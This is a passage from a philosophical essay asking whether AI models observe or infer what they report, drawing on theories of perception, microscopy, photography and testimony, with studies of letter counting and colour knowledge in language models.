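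Turvey, Shaw and colleagues defended Gibson by arguing that the connection between the light and what an animal can do with its surroundings is a law of nature. They note that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that such laws would make direct perception possible but deny that there are any.

We can run the same experiment on a vision-language model. The model's answer stays the same if we change the bone but keep the pixels, and may change if we change the pixels but keep the bone. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning, the model detects pixels and has to infer the bone. But they reach the corresponding conclusion about everyone who can see, so their argument gives no reason to say that people observe fractures and models only infer them.

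The weakest step in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is from "the eye detects light" to "the perceiver infers the room". They defend it mainly by saying that inference was, at the time, the only proposal "in the field". A trained network may be another. Training adjusts its weights until certain patterns of pixels lead to certain answers, and it isn't obvious that this gives the network a premise about how pixels and bones are correlated. Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, seeing flames is different from working out from smoke that there is a fire, and a good account of inference should be able to explain the difference.

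### Inference by a person and processing within one

The most common reply is that the walker herself infers the fire from the smoke, while only her visual system does anything like inferring when she sees flames. If someone asks how she knows about the fire behind the ridge, she can say that she saw smoke. She can't cite the light on her retina to explain how she knows about the flames in front of her, because she knows nothing about that light.

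Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory is compatible with this. In a footnote, they allow that the person may have no access to what the detectors in her eyes register. They also say they are explaining what causes perceptual judgements and setting aside what justifies them. Even if a long chain of unconscious inferences caused the walker's belief, she may be fully entitled to say "I can see the flames".

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, objected that information-processing theories tend to conflate perceiving with thinking, so that recognition happens at every stage and seeing becomes a low-grade form of knowing.

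A language model makes a single pass through its network to compute each token. By the personal standard, the processing between layers is like the processing between the retina and the visual cortex. It isn't an inference by the model, even if an engineer finds it useful to describe it as one. But this doesn't show that the model perceives. When a human visual system produces a perception, there is a person who has it. If a model has no equivalent subject, its single pass is neither perception nor inference by anyone.

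A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, for example, "She fell on an outstretched hand. Falls like that usually break the radius. So her radius is probably broken." The premises and the conclusion are in the text, and each new token depends on the sentences before it. If anything a model does counts as inferring from a sign, this does. A model that reasoned this way and then answered "I can see a break" would be presenting an inferred conclusion as an observation.

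Written reasoning doesn't always make clear whether the model observed anything. Suppose it begins, "The image shows a dark line across the end of the radius." The model infers from this sentence that the bone is broken, but the sentence doesn't follow from anything written earlier. "Inferences need premises," as Fodor and Pylyshyn put it, and at least some of those premises must come from something other than inference. If the model received the X-ray, the sentence about the dark line may be an observation report. Otherwise, the model made up the premise, even though its reasoning from that premise was sensible.

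The written steps may also have little effect on the answer. A model could reach "radius" from the description of the fall and still write a paragraph about a dark line that doesn't affect its answer. Changing the sentence about the line and letting the model continue would show whether the answer depends on it. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it. Such an explanation is more like the physicist's appeal to the vapour trail, which may justify her report without being how she arrived at it.

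### Premises a system can use

By a stricter standard, an inference must start from something the reasoner represents and can use. The walker can use "there is smoke behind the ridge" to conclude that there is a fire, to guess the direction of the wind, or to tell a friend where to look. She can't use the pattern of light on her retina in any of these ways.

A system can represent something without inferring anything from it. Dretske, in work quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, held that a gauge's reading represents whatever would make the gauge give that reading if it were working properly. If the needle of a working gauge moves to a certain position when the pressure is 10 pounds per square inch, then a gauge with its needle in that position represents the pressure as 10, even if the gauge is broken and the pressure is really 30. The gauge represents a pressure but draws no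 conclusion from it. In the same way, a vector in a network's early layers may represent an edge in the picture without being a premise from which the model infers a fracture.

A model that receives an X-ray probably cannot use the pixel values as premises. It can describe the fracture, but it probably cannot list the brightness of each pixel it relied on. By contrast, if the context window contains the words "I fell on my outstretched hand", the model can quote them, answer questions about them and draw other conclusions from them. A single pass from these words to "radius" therefore starts from a usable premise. By this standard, a model can infer without writing out its reasoning, and the chatbot with the failed upload probably did.

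This conflicts with the personal standard, which treats everything within a single pass as processing. A person can also infer something in an instant without putting the steps into words. The driver who glances at the gauge and says "We're out of petrol" has a premise she could state, and it would be odd to deny that she used it just because she didn't recite it. Whether the premise was available seems a better guide to whether she inferred than whether anyone wrote it down.

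### Background beliefs

People normally revise their inferences when their other beliefs change. If someone tells the walker that a film crew is running a smoke machine behind the ridge, she will give up her conclusion about the fire. Perception is often less affected by what the perceiver believes. Two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other with arrowheads pointing outwards, look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor later built a theory of the mind around such cases. Similarly, John's knowledge about the lighting in the tie shop changes what he claims about the tie, but he is still inclined to call it green.

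Helmholtz would not have accepted this as a clear test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lydia Patton reads him as holding that habit, inference and even deliberate interference can change a person's perceptual experience. Experiments can't easily settle the matter because they usually record judgements. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that what a person says in a perception experiment reflects her expectations and interests as well as what her senses detect.

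In the common design for a vision-language model, this test gives different results for different components. The vision encoder processes the picture without the user's text, so nothing in the question can change its output, just as knowing that the lines with arrowheads are equal in length doesn't change how they look. The language model receives the converted picture and the text together, so a sentence such as "The radiologist found no break" can change its answer even if the picture stays the same.

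Such a change wouldn't show that the model had only inferred its original answer. A doctor might also see a faint line, read the radiologist's opinion and decide that the line was nothing to worry about. An answer that stayed the same wouldn't show that the model perceives, either. A thermostat's reading doesn't change in response to background beliefs, because a thermostat has none. The test is more useful for finding where information from the text can enter the process than for deciding whether the whole process is perception.

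### What each account implies about the wrist

The table applies the accounts to a model that answers "The radius is broken" without writing any reasoning first. In one case it answers from an X-ray, and in the other from only the woman's description of her fall.

| Account or standard | Answer based on the X-ray | Answer based only on the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Dignāga | Not itself a perception, because it uses concepts | A failed inference, because people also fall this way without a break |
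| Nyāya | Perception only if the encoder is a sense in contact with the bone | Not perception |
| Dretske | Secondary seeing, if the model sees the X-ray at all | Not seeing |
| Sellars and Brandom | Observation, if the model is reliable and can answer for its claim | Not observation |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn | Inference from pixels | Inference from words |
| Inference must be by the whole system | Processing, not inference | Processing, not inference |
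| Inference needs a usable premise | Probably not inference | Inference |
| Inference responds to background beliefs | Encoder unaffected by the text, answer open to it | Open to the rest of the text |

The accounts disagree about whether the model that received only the description made an inference, but none of them justifies its writing "I can see". They disagree more seriously about the X-ray, partly over whether a model can perceive at all, and more information about the steps between the pixels and the answer might not settle that question. When the model writes out its reasoning, the last step, from the fall to the fracture, is an inference by any of these standards if the written premises actually contribute to the answer.

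A language model computes probabilities whether or not it receives the X-ray, so the objection that it can't observe anything because it "only computes probabilities" doesn't distinguish the two cases. The engineers' sense of "inference" has the same problem. The human visual system may compute probabilities too, as predictive processing holds, and if it does, the walker still sees the flames.

The objection also treats two kinds of probability as one. In the Bayesian example, 89 per cent was the probability that a patient had a broken wrist. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token. If the model gives "broken" 60 per cent and "fractured" 39 per cent, it hasn't estimated a 60 per cent chance of a break, because both words describe the same injury. We also can't tell from these percentages whether they came from the X-ray or from the woman's account of her fall.

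## Seeing through pictures, instruments and descriptions

Most people would say that a doctor who reads an X-ray can see the break in a bone, even though a detector, some software and a screen stand between her and it. Few would say so if a colleague had described the X-ray to her over the phone. Somewhere between these cases, observing a thing seems to turn into learning about it in some other way. Philosophers of science have argued over where this happens with microscopes and particle detectors, and philosophers of art have had much the same argument about photographs.

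### Microscopes

The American philosopher Grover Maxwell thought there was no particular point at which observing becomes inferring. People look through window panes, glasses, binoculars, low-power microscopes and high-power microscopes, and each step in this series is small. He concluded that the line between what we observe and what we infer has no bearing on what exists.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen counted something as observable only if people could observe it with their unaided senses. Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a later version of his 1981 article "Do We See Through a Microscope?", explains this view before arguing against it. We can open a window to see the tree behind it, and we could in principle travel to Jupiter to see the moons we now see through a telescope. But nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium, so van Fraassen denies that we see one through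 a microscope. He treats trails the same way, because we can see the jet that left a vapour trail once it lands but can never see an electron unaided. On this view, a physicist who reports a mu-meson from its hooked trail hasn't observed one, however good her training.

Van Fraassen counts an object as observable if humans could perceive it with their unaided senses. A broken radius is observable because a surgeon could expose it, but this doesn't settle whether someone looking at an X-ray is observing it. A model has no unaided senses, so we can apply his distinction to its reports only by using the limits of human perception.

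Hacking replies that people who use microscopes also act on what they look at. A biologist can inject fluid into one part of a cell. She watches a glass needle, which she made herself, push through the cell wall, and sees the fluid ooze out as she turns a full-sized screw. If she is clumsy, the wall bursts. It is hard for her to doubt that the part is there when she can do things to it.

His other main argument is about agreement between instruments. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, and the dots might have been artefacts of the microscope. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were. He mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares. Electron and fluorescence micrographs of the same square showed the same arrangement of dots, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes of examining them. The two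 techniques rely on almost unrelated physics, and Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

Two instruments that go wrong independently are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If each scattered five false dots at random over 100 squares, with at most one dot per square, the chance that they would produce the same pattern is about 1 in 75 million. But instruments can also share a source of error. If slicing a platelet damaged it, both microscopes might show the damage. Likewise, agreement between two captions of a photograph gives little protection against a fault in the photograph, and if two similar models wrote the captions, they may share mistakes as well.

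Hacking also replies directly to the point about Jupiter. Manufacturers make the metal grids by drawing a large grid in ink, shrinking it photographically and depositing metal on the result. Under almost any kind of microscope, the tiny grid shows the same letters. People can check what the microscope shows against the large grid they shrank, so they don't need to imagine a trip into the microscopic world.

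These arguments give us good reason to trust microscopes, but we can also trust a careful radiologist's letter without seeing the bone it describes. Hacking therefore needs to explain why looking at a micrograph counts as seeing. He borrows from a microscopy textbook the idea that an image is a map of the interactions between a specimen and the radiation that forms the image. If the map is good, in that it preserves the spatial relations between parts of the specimen, we see the specimen with the microscope.

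Hacking contrasts two pictures of a cell on a television screen: a digitised image from a microscope, and an accurate picture that someone painted with an electronic brush after studying the cell. A person looking at the digitised image is looking at the cell, but a person looking at the painting sees only a drawing of it. Hacking also says that a pilot sees the terrain on a display that digitises it, shortens the distances and exaggerates the heights, so digital processing doesn't rule out seeing. By this standard, cutting an X-ray into patches and converting them to vectors doesn't alone rule out seeing either, provided that the vectors preserve how the parts of the picture are arranged.

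### Neutrinos from the Sun

Dudley Shapere, another American philosopher of science, separated observation from images altogether. In "The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy" (1982), he argued that physicists directly observe the centre of the Sun by means of neutrinos, particles that pass through most matter without interacting with it. He proposed two conditions. Someone directly observes an object if:

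1. an appropriate receptor receives information from the object; and
2. the information travels from the object to the receptor without interference.

The receptor can be a detector instead of an eye. Light from the Sun's core fails the second condition because matter absorbs, scatters and re-emits it countless times before it escapes, so physicists who study sunlight must infer what the core is like. Most neutrinos from the core fly straight out and reach the Earth about eight minutes later, where a large underground detector catches a few of them.

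A neutrino is very likely, but not certain, to arrive "without interference". Physicists have also discovered since 1982 that many solar neutrinos change type on the way. It seems more reasonable to ask how much the information has changed than whether anything interfered with it at all, in which case direct observation is a matter of degree.

Shapere's conditions have the same difficulty with thermostats as the modified version of Lewis's, since a thermostat's sensor receives information about the air around it with hardly any interference. One response is to accept that thermostats observe and distinguish two kinds of observation. *Technology-Mediated Observation* reports a proposal by the philosopher Roberto Torretti, who calls observation "personal" when awareness accompanies it and "impersonal" when an artefact is the receiver. A thermostat or a model could then observe that a room is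 cold, but only impersonally, although a model's "I can see" suggests the personal kind.

It is also unclear what the receptor is when someone sends a model an X-ray. If the receptor is the detector in the clinic, the observation ended before the model received anything, and the model only interprets the result, as physicists interpret the output of a neutrino detector. If the receptor is the model, shrinking the image and compressing it into visual tokens may count as interference. Someone can check the processed image to see whether a hairline crack survived these steps, but that won't settle which component did the observing.

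### Photographs and other people's beliefs

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, argues that we literally see our dead relatives when we look at photographs of them. In his view, we see through a photograph as we see through a mirror or a telescope.

In *On Pictorially Mediated Mind-Object Relations*, Pepp describes Walton's argument as a slippery slope. If we see things in mirrors, the argument goes, then we also see them on closed-circuit television, and so in live broadcasts, recordings and still photographs. Walton challenges his opponents to find a condition on seeing that rules out photographs but not mirrors.

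Walton argues that we see through photographs but not through paintings. If a rat sits unnoticed in the corner of a kitchen, a photograph of the kitchen will still show it. A painter who doesn't notice the rat will leave it out, and a painter who hallucinates one may put it in. The kitchen affects the painting only through what the painter believes is there. Walton's test is to imagine a different scene while keeping everyone's beliefs the same. The photograph would change, but the painting generally wouldn't. A written description also fails the test, because its content depends on what the writer believes about the kitchen.

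This kind of dependence can survive repeated copying. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, Magnus (2023) traces a picture of Abraham Lincoln from an early photograph on metal to a photograph of that photograph, then to a magazine print and a digital scan. Magnus argues that if we can see Lincoln in the original, we can see him in the scan. The number of steps doesn't matter as long as none of them depends on someone's beliefs about Lincoln's face.

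Many philosophers still find it hard to accept that we see Lincoln when we look at a photograph of him. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll object that ordinary seeing lets us tell where a thing is in relation to us. Walton replies that someone looking at a carnation through a long series of mirrors still sees it, despite having no idea where it is. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, avoid this reply by dropping the requirement that the viewer know where the object is. Instead, they require the visual process to carry information about the object's location relative to the viewer. Mirrors provide this information even when the viewer is too confused to use it, but a photograph doesn't, because its owner can move it across the world without changing the image.

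In *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, Yetter-Chappell (2017) argues that a person can see something without learning where it is. She imagines someone with detachable prosthetic eyes that send signals to the brain wirelessly. A friend steals the eyes at night and leaves them on his kitchen table. In the morning, the owner sees a strange kitchen and has no idea where it is. Cohen and Meskin could answer that the eyes still carry information about where things are relative to the eyes, but Yetter-Chappell points out that a camera also carries information about where things are relative to the camera.

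An uploaded photograph carries no information about where the scene is relative to the model, and a model on a server may not have a relevant location at all. On Cohen and Meskin's view, such a model can't see the scene, although it might still see the picture. A robot whose camera moves with its body would satisfy their requirement, even if it ran the same model.

Yetter-Chappell also rejects Walton's ban on beliefs. If a prosthetic eye can contain a computer, she sees no reason why a person couldn't also be a reliable link in the chain. Suppose a firm sells an "automatic" captioning service but secretly pays a worker to write some of the captions. When the software and the worker write the same sentence, the model gets identical input. Walton must treat the two captions differently because of a fact the model can't detect. This may be acceptable in an account of where knowledge comes from,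 but it can't help the model decide whether to write "I can see".

### Houses, horses and barns

Software can write captions without anyone holding a belief about the scene, so Walton's condition that no one's beliefs be involved doesn't exclude them. Walton anticipated this case by imagining a machine that detects light and prints a description of what is in front of it. He thought it obvious that people who read the printout don't see the scene. Magnus writes, "The machine that Walton imagined now exists".

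Walton distinguishes seeing a thing, directly or in a photograph, from reading about it by the mistakes people make. Someone who looks at a house or a photograph of one may mistake it for a barn or a woodshed because these look alike, while someone who reads about a house may mistake it for a horse or a hearse because the words look alike. Walton argues that we see something only if the things we are likely to confuse are really similar. Hacking notes that people make much the same sorts of mistake with microscopes as with the naked eye, which makes it more natural to say that they see with a microscope.

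Magnus applied the point to software that generates images from text. He asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat", and the result looked like Lincoln. He argues that the picture even depends on Lincoln's face in the right way, since the software learned from photographs of him. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the generated nose would look different. But when Magnus asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon", he got a man who looked little like Lincoln. According to an earlier blog post, *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022), Midjourney reliably drew Marx when given his name, but "karl marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment and a bird on a door knob. A camera can blur Marx or make him look like another bearded man, but misspelling his name can't change the photograph.

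The same reasoning could help show how a model reached an answer. Suppose a model describes a harbour and mentions "a tall grey bird on the quay", but the object there is a machine for lifting cargo. The bird and the machine don't look alike, but both are called "crane", so the model probably received the word and not a picture. If it had called the machine a drilling rig, which looks similar, a picture would be the more likely source.

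Walton's examples may work less well for language models than for people. A model receives tokens, not letters, so "house" and "horse" may not be especially similar as inputs. Words with two meanings and misspellings that turn one word into another are better sources of telltale errors.

How strongly a single error indicates whether a model worked from a picture or a caption depends on how often each produces that kind of error. Suppose, for illustration, that ambiguous words account for 2 per cent of a model's errors when it works from pictures and 30 per cent when it works from captions. If the model makes errors equally often with both, and we have no other reason to favour either, an error of this kind is 15 times as likely to have come from a caption as from a picture. Researchers would have to measure the real figures for each model.

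A look-alike error is stronger evidence that a picture was involved somewhere than that the model received one. A captioning program might mistake a heron for a crane and pass the word "crane" to a text-only model, which then repeats the mistake. Guessing can also produce errors that fit neither pattern. For example, a model may add a fishing boat to a harbour scene because harbours usually have them, even if neither the picture nor the caption includes one. This method can't be used on correct answers, because they contain no error to examine.

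### Perceiving through language

Listeners also mishear words. *The Publicity of Meaning and the Perceptual Approach* (2017) gives the example of a listener who seems to hear a friend say that he has bought a new goat. She knows that he went to the mall and hates goats, so she infers that he must have said something else, presumably "coat". Listeners don't usually seem to need such an inference, so some philosophers hold that fluent speakers perceive what someone has said, and not just the sounds. Even on this view, the listener perceives what her friend said, not the coat itself.

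On the usual view, she learns about the coat by testimony, that is, by taking someone's word for it. According to Magnus, the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor uses testimony to distinguish handmade pictures from photographs. A photograph can give its viewer knowledge that the photographer never had, such as that there was a rat in the kitchen. Someone looking at a painting can learn from it only what the painter knew, and has to rely on the painter's skill and honesty.

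Fake photographs seem to threaten this distinction. Regina Rini has suggested that if any picture might be a forgery, photographs may become mere testimony, because we have to trust whoever presents them. Magnus disagrees, arguing that we may need someone's word that an image is a real photograph, but not for what it shows. The woman who uploads an X-ray of her wrist gives the model both kinds of evidence. The model has only her word that the wrist is hers, but the picture itself shows the break. If the clinic sent her another patient's X-ray, her testimony is false even though the picture is accurate.

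Against the usual view, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan argues in *Direct Perception Through Language* that understanding language is "simply another form of sensory perception of the world". She starts from natural signs, such as a sound in her house that is a sign that the dehumidifier has come on. If one thing is a sign of a second, and the second is a sign of a third, then the first is also a sign of the third. Millikan holds that perceiving is translating such signs into inner representations of what they signify, and the perceiver doesn't have to reason about the intermediate steps. Words can carry information about a dehumidifier just as the sound does, and a listener can go straight from the words to a belief about the machine.

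This would mean that someone who reads a radiologist's letter about a fracture perceives the fracture. Sellars's account seemed to allow this by accident, but Millikan welcomes it. She thinks perception through mirrors, television, photographs or sentences is no less direct, so long as the person processes them without inference.

*Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* objects that seeing a cup on a table differs greatly from being told about it. Someone who sees the cup in good light also sees something of its shape, its colour and where on the table it stands. The sentence "There is a cup on the table" doesn't specify any of this. Millikan accepts that this is a major difference. It may not be decisive, because a long description can contain more detail than a blurred photograph. Still, a picture, unlike most descriptions, gives details that nobody chose to include.

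Another objection is that understanding a sentence requires recognising what the speaker intends, a view that goes back to Grice. Jacob, in *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception*, argues that Millikan can't do without a psychological mechanism of this kind. Suppose a harbour master writes that the water is "up to the third step". The reader has to work out whether she counts from the top or the bottom, which looks more like interpreting a person than perceiving the water. Millikan can reply that readers who know local usage don't stop to think about it, just as people don't think about the light on their retinas.

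### One harbour, five inputs

The accounts disagree most clearly when the same scene reaches a model in different forms. At two o'clock, a crane stands idle on a quay, and the rising tide has just covered the third step of a stone staircase. A user asks where the water is. The model receives only one of the following:

- a photograph taken at two o'clock;
- a caption that another model wrote from that photograph: "A crane beside the water";
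- a message from the harbour master: "Crane's idle. Water's up to the third step";
- a table from sensors on the quay, which gives the water level as 3.4 metres, the wind speed as 9 metres per second and the load on the crane as zero;
- a water level of 2.4 metres, marked one o'clock.

Most of these philosophers wrote about people, so the table extends their accounts to models. It leaves open whether a model can perceive and covers only whether each route is good enough for observing the harbour. For Shapere's account, it treats the camera and sensors as the receptors.

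| Account | Photograph | Machine caption | Human message | Sensor table | Hour-old reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Fraassen | No, not unaided | No | No | No | No |
| Hacking | Yes, if it is a good map | No | No | Not as a short table | No |
| Shapere | Yes | Doubtful, most information lost | No, her judgement intervenes | Yes, for what the sensors measure | Yes, for one o'clock |
| Walton | Yes | No, errors follow words | No, depends on her beliefs | No, errors follow digits | No, errors follow digits |
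| Cohen and Meskin | No, gives no location relative to the viewer | No | No | No | No |
| Millikan | Yes | Yes, for what it mentions | Yes, if reliable | Yes, if read without inference | Yes, for one o'clock |
| Usual view of testimony | Perception | Fits neither category well | Testimony | Inference from instruments | Inference from an instrument |

The machine caption is hard to reconcile with the usual view because nobody vouches for it. Testimony passes on what a speaker knows, and it is doubtful that a captioning program knows anything. The caption also lacks most of what makes a photograph useful. It doesn't mention the steps, so a model that answers "the third step" from it is guessing, whichever theory of perception is correct.

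A digital photograph and the sensor table are both tables of numbers, but someone can see the harbour only in the photograph. Hacking's idea of a map offers an explanation, because the pixels preserve how the crane, the steps and the water are arranged, and the three sensor readings don't. A grid of thousands of depth measurements would preserve the shape of the harbour floor. Hacking accepts acoustic microscopes, which turn sound signals into a spatial image in much the same way, so he would presumably say that someone could see the harbour floor with such a grid once a computer had plotted it. Unlike a person, a model might be able to use the numbers without a plot.

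Walton's point about errors also applies to sensor readings. Someone who misreads a needle on a dial usually gets a nearby value, such as 3.5 for 3.4, while someone who misreads digits can get 8.4 or 4.3. By this standard, reading a dial is more like seeing than reading a digital display is, but it isn't enough for seeing what the dial measures, as Dretske's fuel gauge illustrates. The philosopher Edwin Martin raised a related objection. Seismographs and footprints record their causes as mechanically as cameras do, yet nobody sees an earthquake in a seismogram. Walton (1986), in *Looking Again through Photographs*, answers that independence from human action is only one of the conditions for perceiving.

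According to Cohen and Meskin, a thermometer carries information about its room because a temperature of 72°F is much more probable when the thermometer reads 72 than when it doesn't, and because the reading would have been different at another temperature. It carries no information about another room that happens to be at 72°F. In this sense, the water sensor gives the model more information about the tide than most people could get from the photograph. The model still has to know how high the third step is to answer the user's question, and if it works out the answer from the reading, it is inferring.

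The hour-old reading also raises the problem of delay. Moon, in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, proposes that normal, literal seeing must happen in real time. Yetter-Chappell thinks delay makes no difference. Light always takes time to arrive, and we see stars as they were long ago, including some that may no longer exist. Someone using a mirror app on an old, slow phone still sees her face in it. Yetter-Chappell finds no point at which a longer delay would turn seeing into something else.

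Even if she is right, the observer sees the object as it was. A star-gazer who says "That star exists" is assuming that it hasn't burned out. Stars rarely burn out in the time their light takes to reach us, but a tide can easily rise by a metre in an hour. If the model answers "The water is at 2.4 metres", its answer is a metre too low, even though the sensor worked perfectly. It could combine the old reading with a tide table and estimate 3.4 metres, which would be correct, but a prediction rather than an observation. Its input best supports the report that the water was at 2.4 metres at one o'clock.

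## What a text-only model can observe

When a harbour master writes "Water's up to the third step" to a text-only model, the model can observe her message but not the harbour. It can reply "You wrote that the water is at the third step" because her words are in its context window. If it says "The water is at the third step", it is relying on her account of the harbour.

The difference between receiving a thing and receiving a trace of it is easy to overlook because many of the things people ask models about are texts. A poem consists of words in a certain order, so a model that has received all the words in that order has received the poem. A street consists of tarmac and houses, so a text-only model can receive only traces of it, however many words it is given. A text can also contain another text. If a lawyer's letter quotes clause 9 of a lease correctly, the model has received clause 9,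 but if the letter summarises the clause, the model has received only a description of it.

A "document" can mean the words or the paper, and a text-only model observes only the words. Suppose a man pastes the text of his aunt's will into a chat and asks whether it is valid. The model can read that the house goes to him, but a will's validity usually depends on who signed it and in front of whom, which are facts about the original paper. If the pasted text ends "Signed, M. Doyle", the model has received only a claim that she signed. It might truthfully say that it has read the will, but not that it has seen her signature.

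David Chalmers (2024) makes a similar distinction about knowledge in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He imagines a being that understands and produces language but has no other contact with the world. If someone tells it "I am conscious", it can know at least that it is receiving that sentence. Whether it can also know that the speaker is conscious depends on how testimony works. It can use the word "that" for a sentence it has received, but it can refer to someone in the street as "that person" only by borrowing the phrase from a speaker who picked her out by looking.

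### The letters in "strawberry"

Even text doesn't reach a model in the form people see. For years, models asked how many r's are in "strawberry" tended to answer "two". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, attributes the mistake to the model never having seen the word as a sequence of letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4's software splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". To answer correctly in one step, the model must have learned that the first piece contains one r, the second none and the third two.

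Unlike the typeface, the spelling is preserved, since software can turn the three tokens back into the ten letters. But the model has to learn which letters each token stands for. The same word can also be split into different tokens, depending on whether it has a capital letter or a bracket in front. Rabe and his co-workers counted 22 different tokens across the variants of "strawberry" they tried.

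Another experiment compared two models of about 800 million weights trained on the same data, one with information about each token's letters mixed into its vector. On 2,450 counting questions, the ordinary model was right 12.6 per cent of the time and the one with spelling information 27.4 per cent. Neither model could spell a word backwards. The missing letters therefore matter, but a model that has them can still be bad at counting.

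Some models encode the right letter count internally but still answer incorrectly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked twelve small models from 2024 to count a letter in a balanced set of words, where it occurred once, twice or three times. The basic models scored close to 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, and several answered "1" almost every time. The researchers then trained simple classifiers called probes to read the count from the models' internal vectors. In most layers, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on words not used in their training. The models' last layers then pushed the answer towards a stock reply.

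Something inside these models depends on the letters in a word, but their answers hardly do, like the doctor who sees the break in an X-ray but gives the diagnosis she would have given anyway. However, a probe shows only that information about the letters is available, not that the model uses it. Training stored the information that the probe finds in the vector for "berry", and the user's choice of word only retrieves it.

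Newer models do much better, though unevenly. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) asked eight open-weight models how many letters were in a word. Without writing out any reasoning, the models were right 97.7 per cent of the time when the word was a single token, but only 46.2 per cent of the time when it was six or more tokens. When they wrote out their reasoning, those figures were 100 and 75 per cent. Some of the gap may be due to word length, because words with six or more tokens are usually long.

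The result for single tokens fits poorly with the simplest explanation of the strawberry mistake. A model can't see any of the letters in a one-token word, yet the models handled these words best. Presumably they had learned the length of each such word, as a person knows that a week has seven days without counting them. When a word is split into more tokens, the model has to combine several remembered facts, and it can go wrong at any of them. The journalist Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, doubts the usual explanation because the pieces of such a common word must be familiar to any model. But a model can be familiar with a token without knowing its spelling, and even if it knows how each piece is spelled, it can still add up the letters incorrectly.

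The models can't have relied only on memory of whole words to get the right answers, because they could also count letters in random strings. Larni and his colleagues matched each English word with a random string of the same length. Tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters per token, compared with 3.2 for the English words. Of 197 comparisons across models and tasks, 25 showed a significant difference between English words and random strings, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

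ChatGPT's official account announced on 28 April 2026 that the chatbot could now say how many r's are in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reported that users soon got it to fail by asking about "cranberry" instead. That word also has three r's, so a model that had memorised "three" would have passed. Opper, a software vendor, asked four models from 2026 the "strawberry" question, and all of them answered "three". Yank-Jacobs found in June that ChatGPT still miscounted the n's in the days of the week, but his question didn't contain the names of the days, so a person would have had to recall their spelling too.

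A correct count of the r's in "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model observed the letters, because the answer is now widely available online. A misspelling such as "strrawberry" is a better test. Anyone looking at the page can see that it has four r's, and a model that says "three" has answered for the usual spelling instead of the word it received. If a model gives the right count for any misspelling or random string, its answer depends on the letters, and that dependence is the part of observation that Lewis's condition captures.

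A text-only model counting the letters in a word is comparable to a person who hears the word over the telephone. She hears "strawberry", remembers how to spell it and counts three r's without seeing any letters. If the caller is reading from a misspelt sign, she will get the sign's spelling wrong. The model is somewhat better placed, because a misspelling changes the tokens it receives, but it still has to work out the letters from tokens, which don't look like letters.

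Many models now spell a word out before counting its letters. In Opper's test, Claude Fable 5 spelled "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" and then gave the positions of the three r's. Spelling the word out gives the model separate letters to count, but the model wrote those letters itself, so its count is an inference from its own spelling. If it leaves out an r, the count will be wrong even if it counts carefully.

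According to *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), models that receive a text as single characters rebuild the words internally and rely on those words to understand it. They therefore don't treat the letters as a human speller would.

### What text teaches about colour

A text-only model has never received colour as input, but it can say that orange is closer to red than to blue. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested how closely this knowledge matches human colour vision. They took the vectors that text-only models had learned for colour words and compared the distances between them with distances in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which colours that look more different to people are further apart. The two arrangements corresponded to a significant degree, and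 more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect its colour words to something outside ordinary language. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the experiment in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the researchers gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples that paired names of reds with the three numbers computers use to specify a colour. From these, GPT-3 could work out which numbers should go with names of blues.

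Patel and Pavlick also tested directions with small grids of zeros that contained a single 1. After some examples, GPT-3 could say whether the 1 was to the left or the right, and after examples with only north and east, it could also handle south and west. Because GPT-3 might have memorised such pairings from the internet, they also rotated the grids, which made the ordinary words for directions wrong. GPT-3 still learned the new scheme from examples.

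Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that a match in structure has limits, because different sets of things can stand in the same relations to one another. If every colour were swapped for its opposite on the colour wheel, orange would still lie between red and yellow.

Models also seem to learn some things from text better than others. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use each part of the body to interact with it. Models agreed with people most about features unrelated to the senses, less about sensory ones and least about movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on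 visual features. It is unclear how to interpret the low scores, though, because a person asked how much she experiences a ball with her feet can report her own experience, while a model without feet can only predict what people say.

People blind from birth also know a good deal about how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 such people and two groups of sighted people sort and compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour. The pattern of answers suggested that blind participants worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, colour should have been easiest for them, since sighted people found it easiest to put into words.

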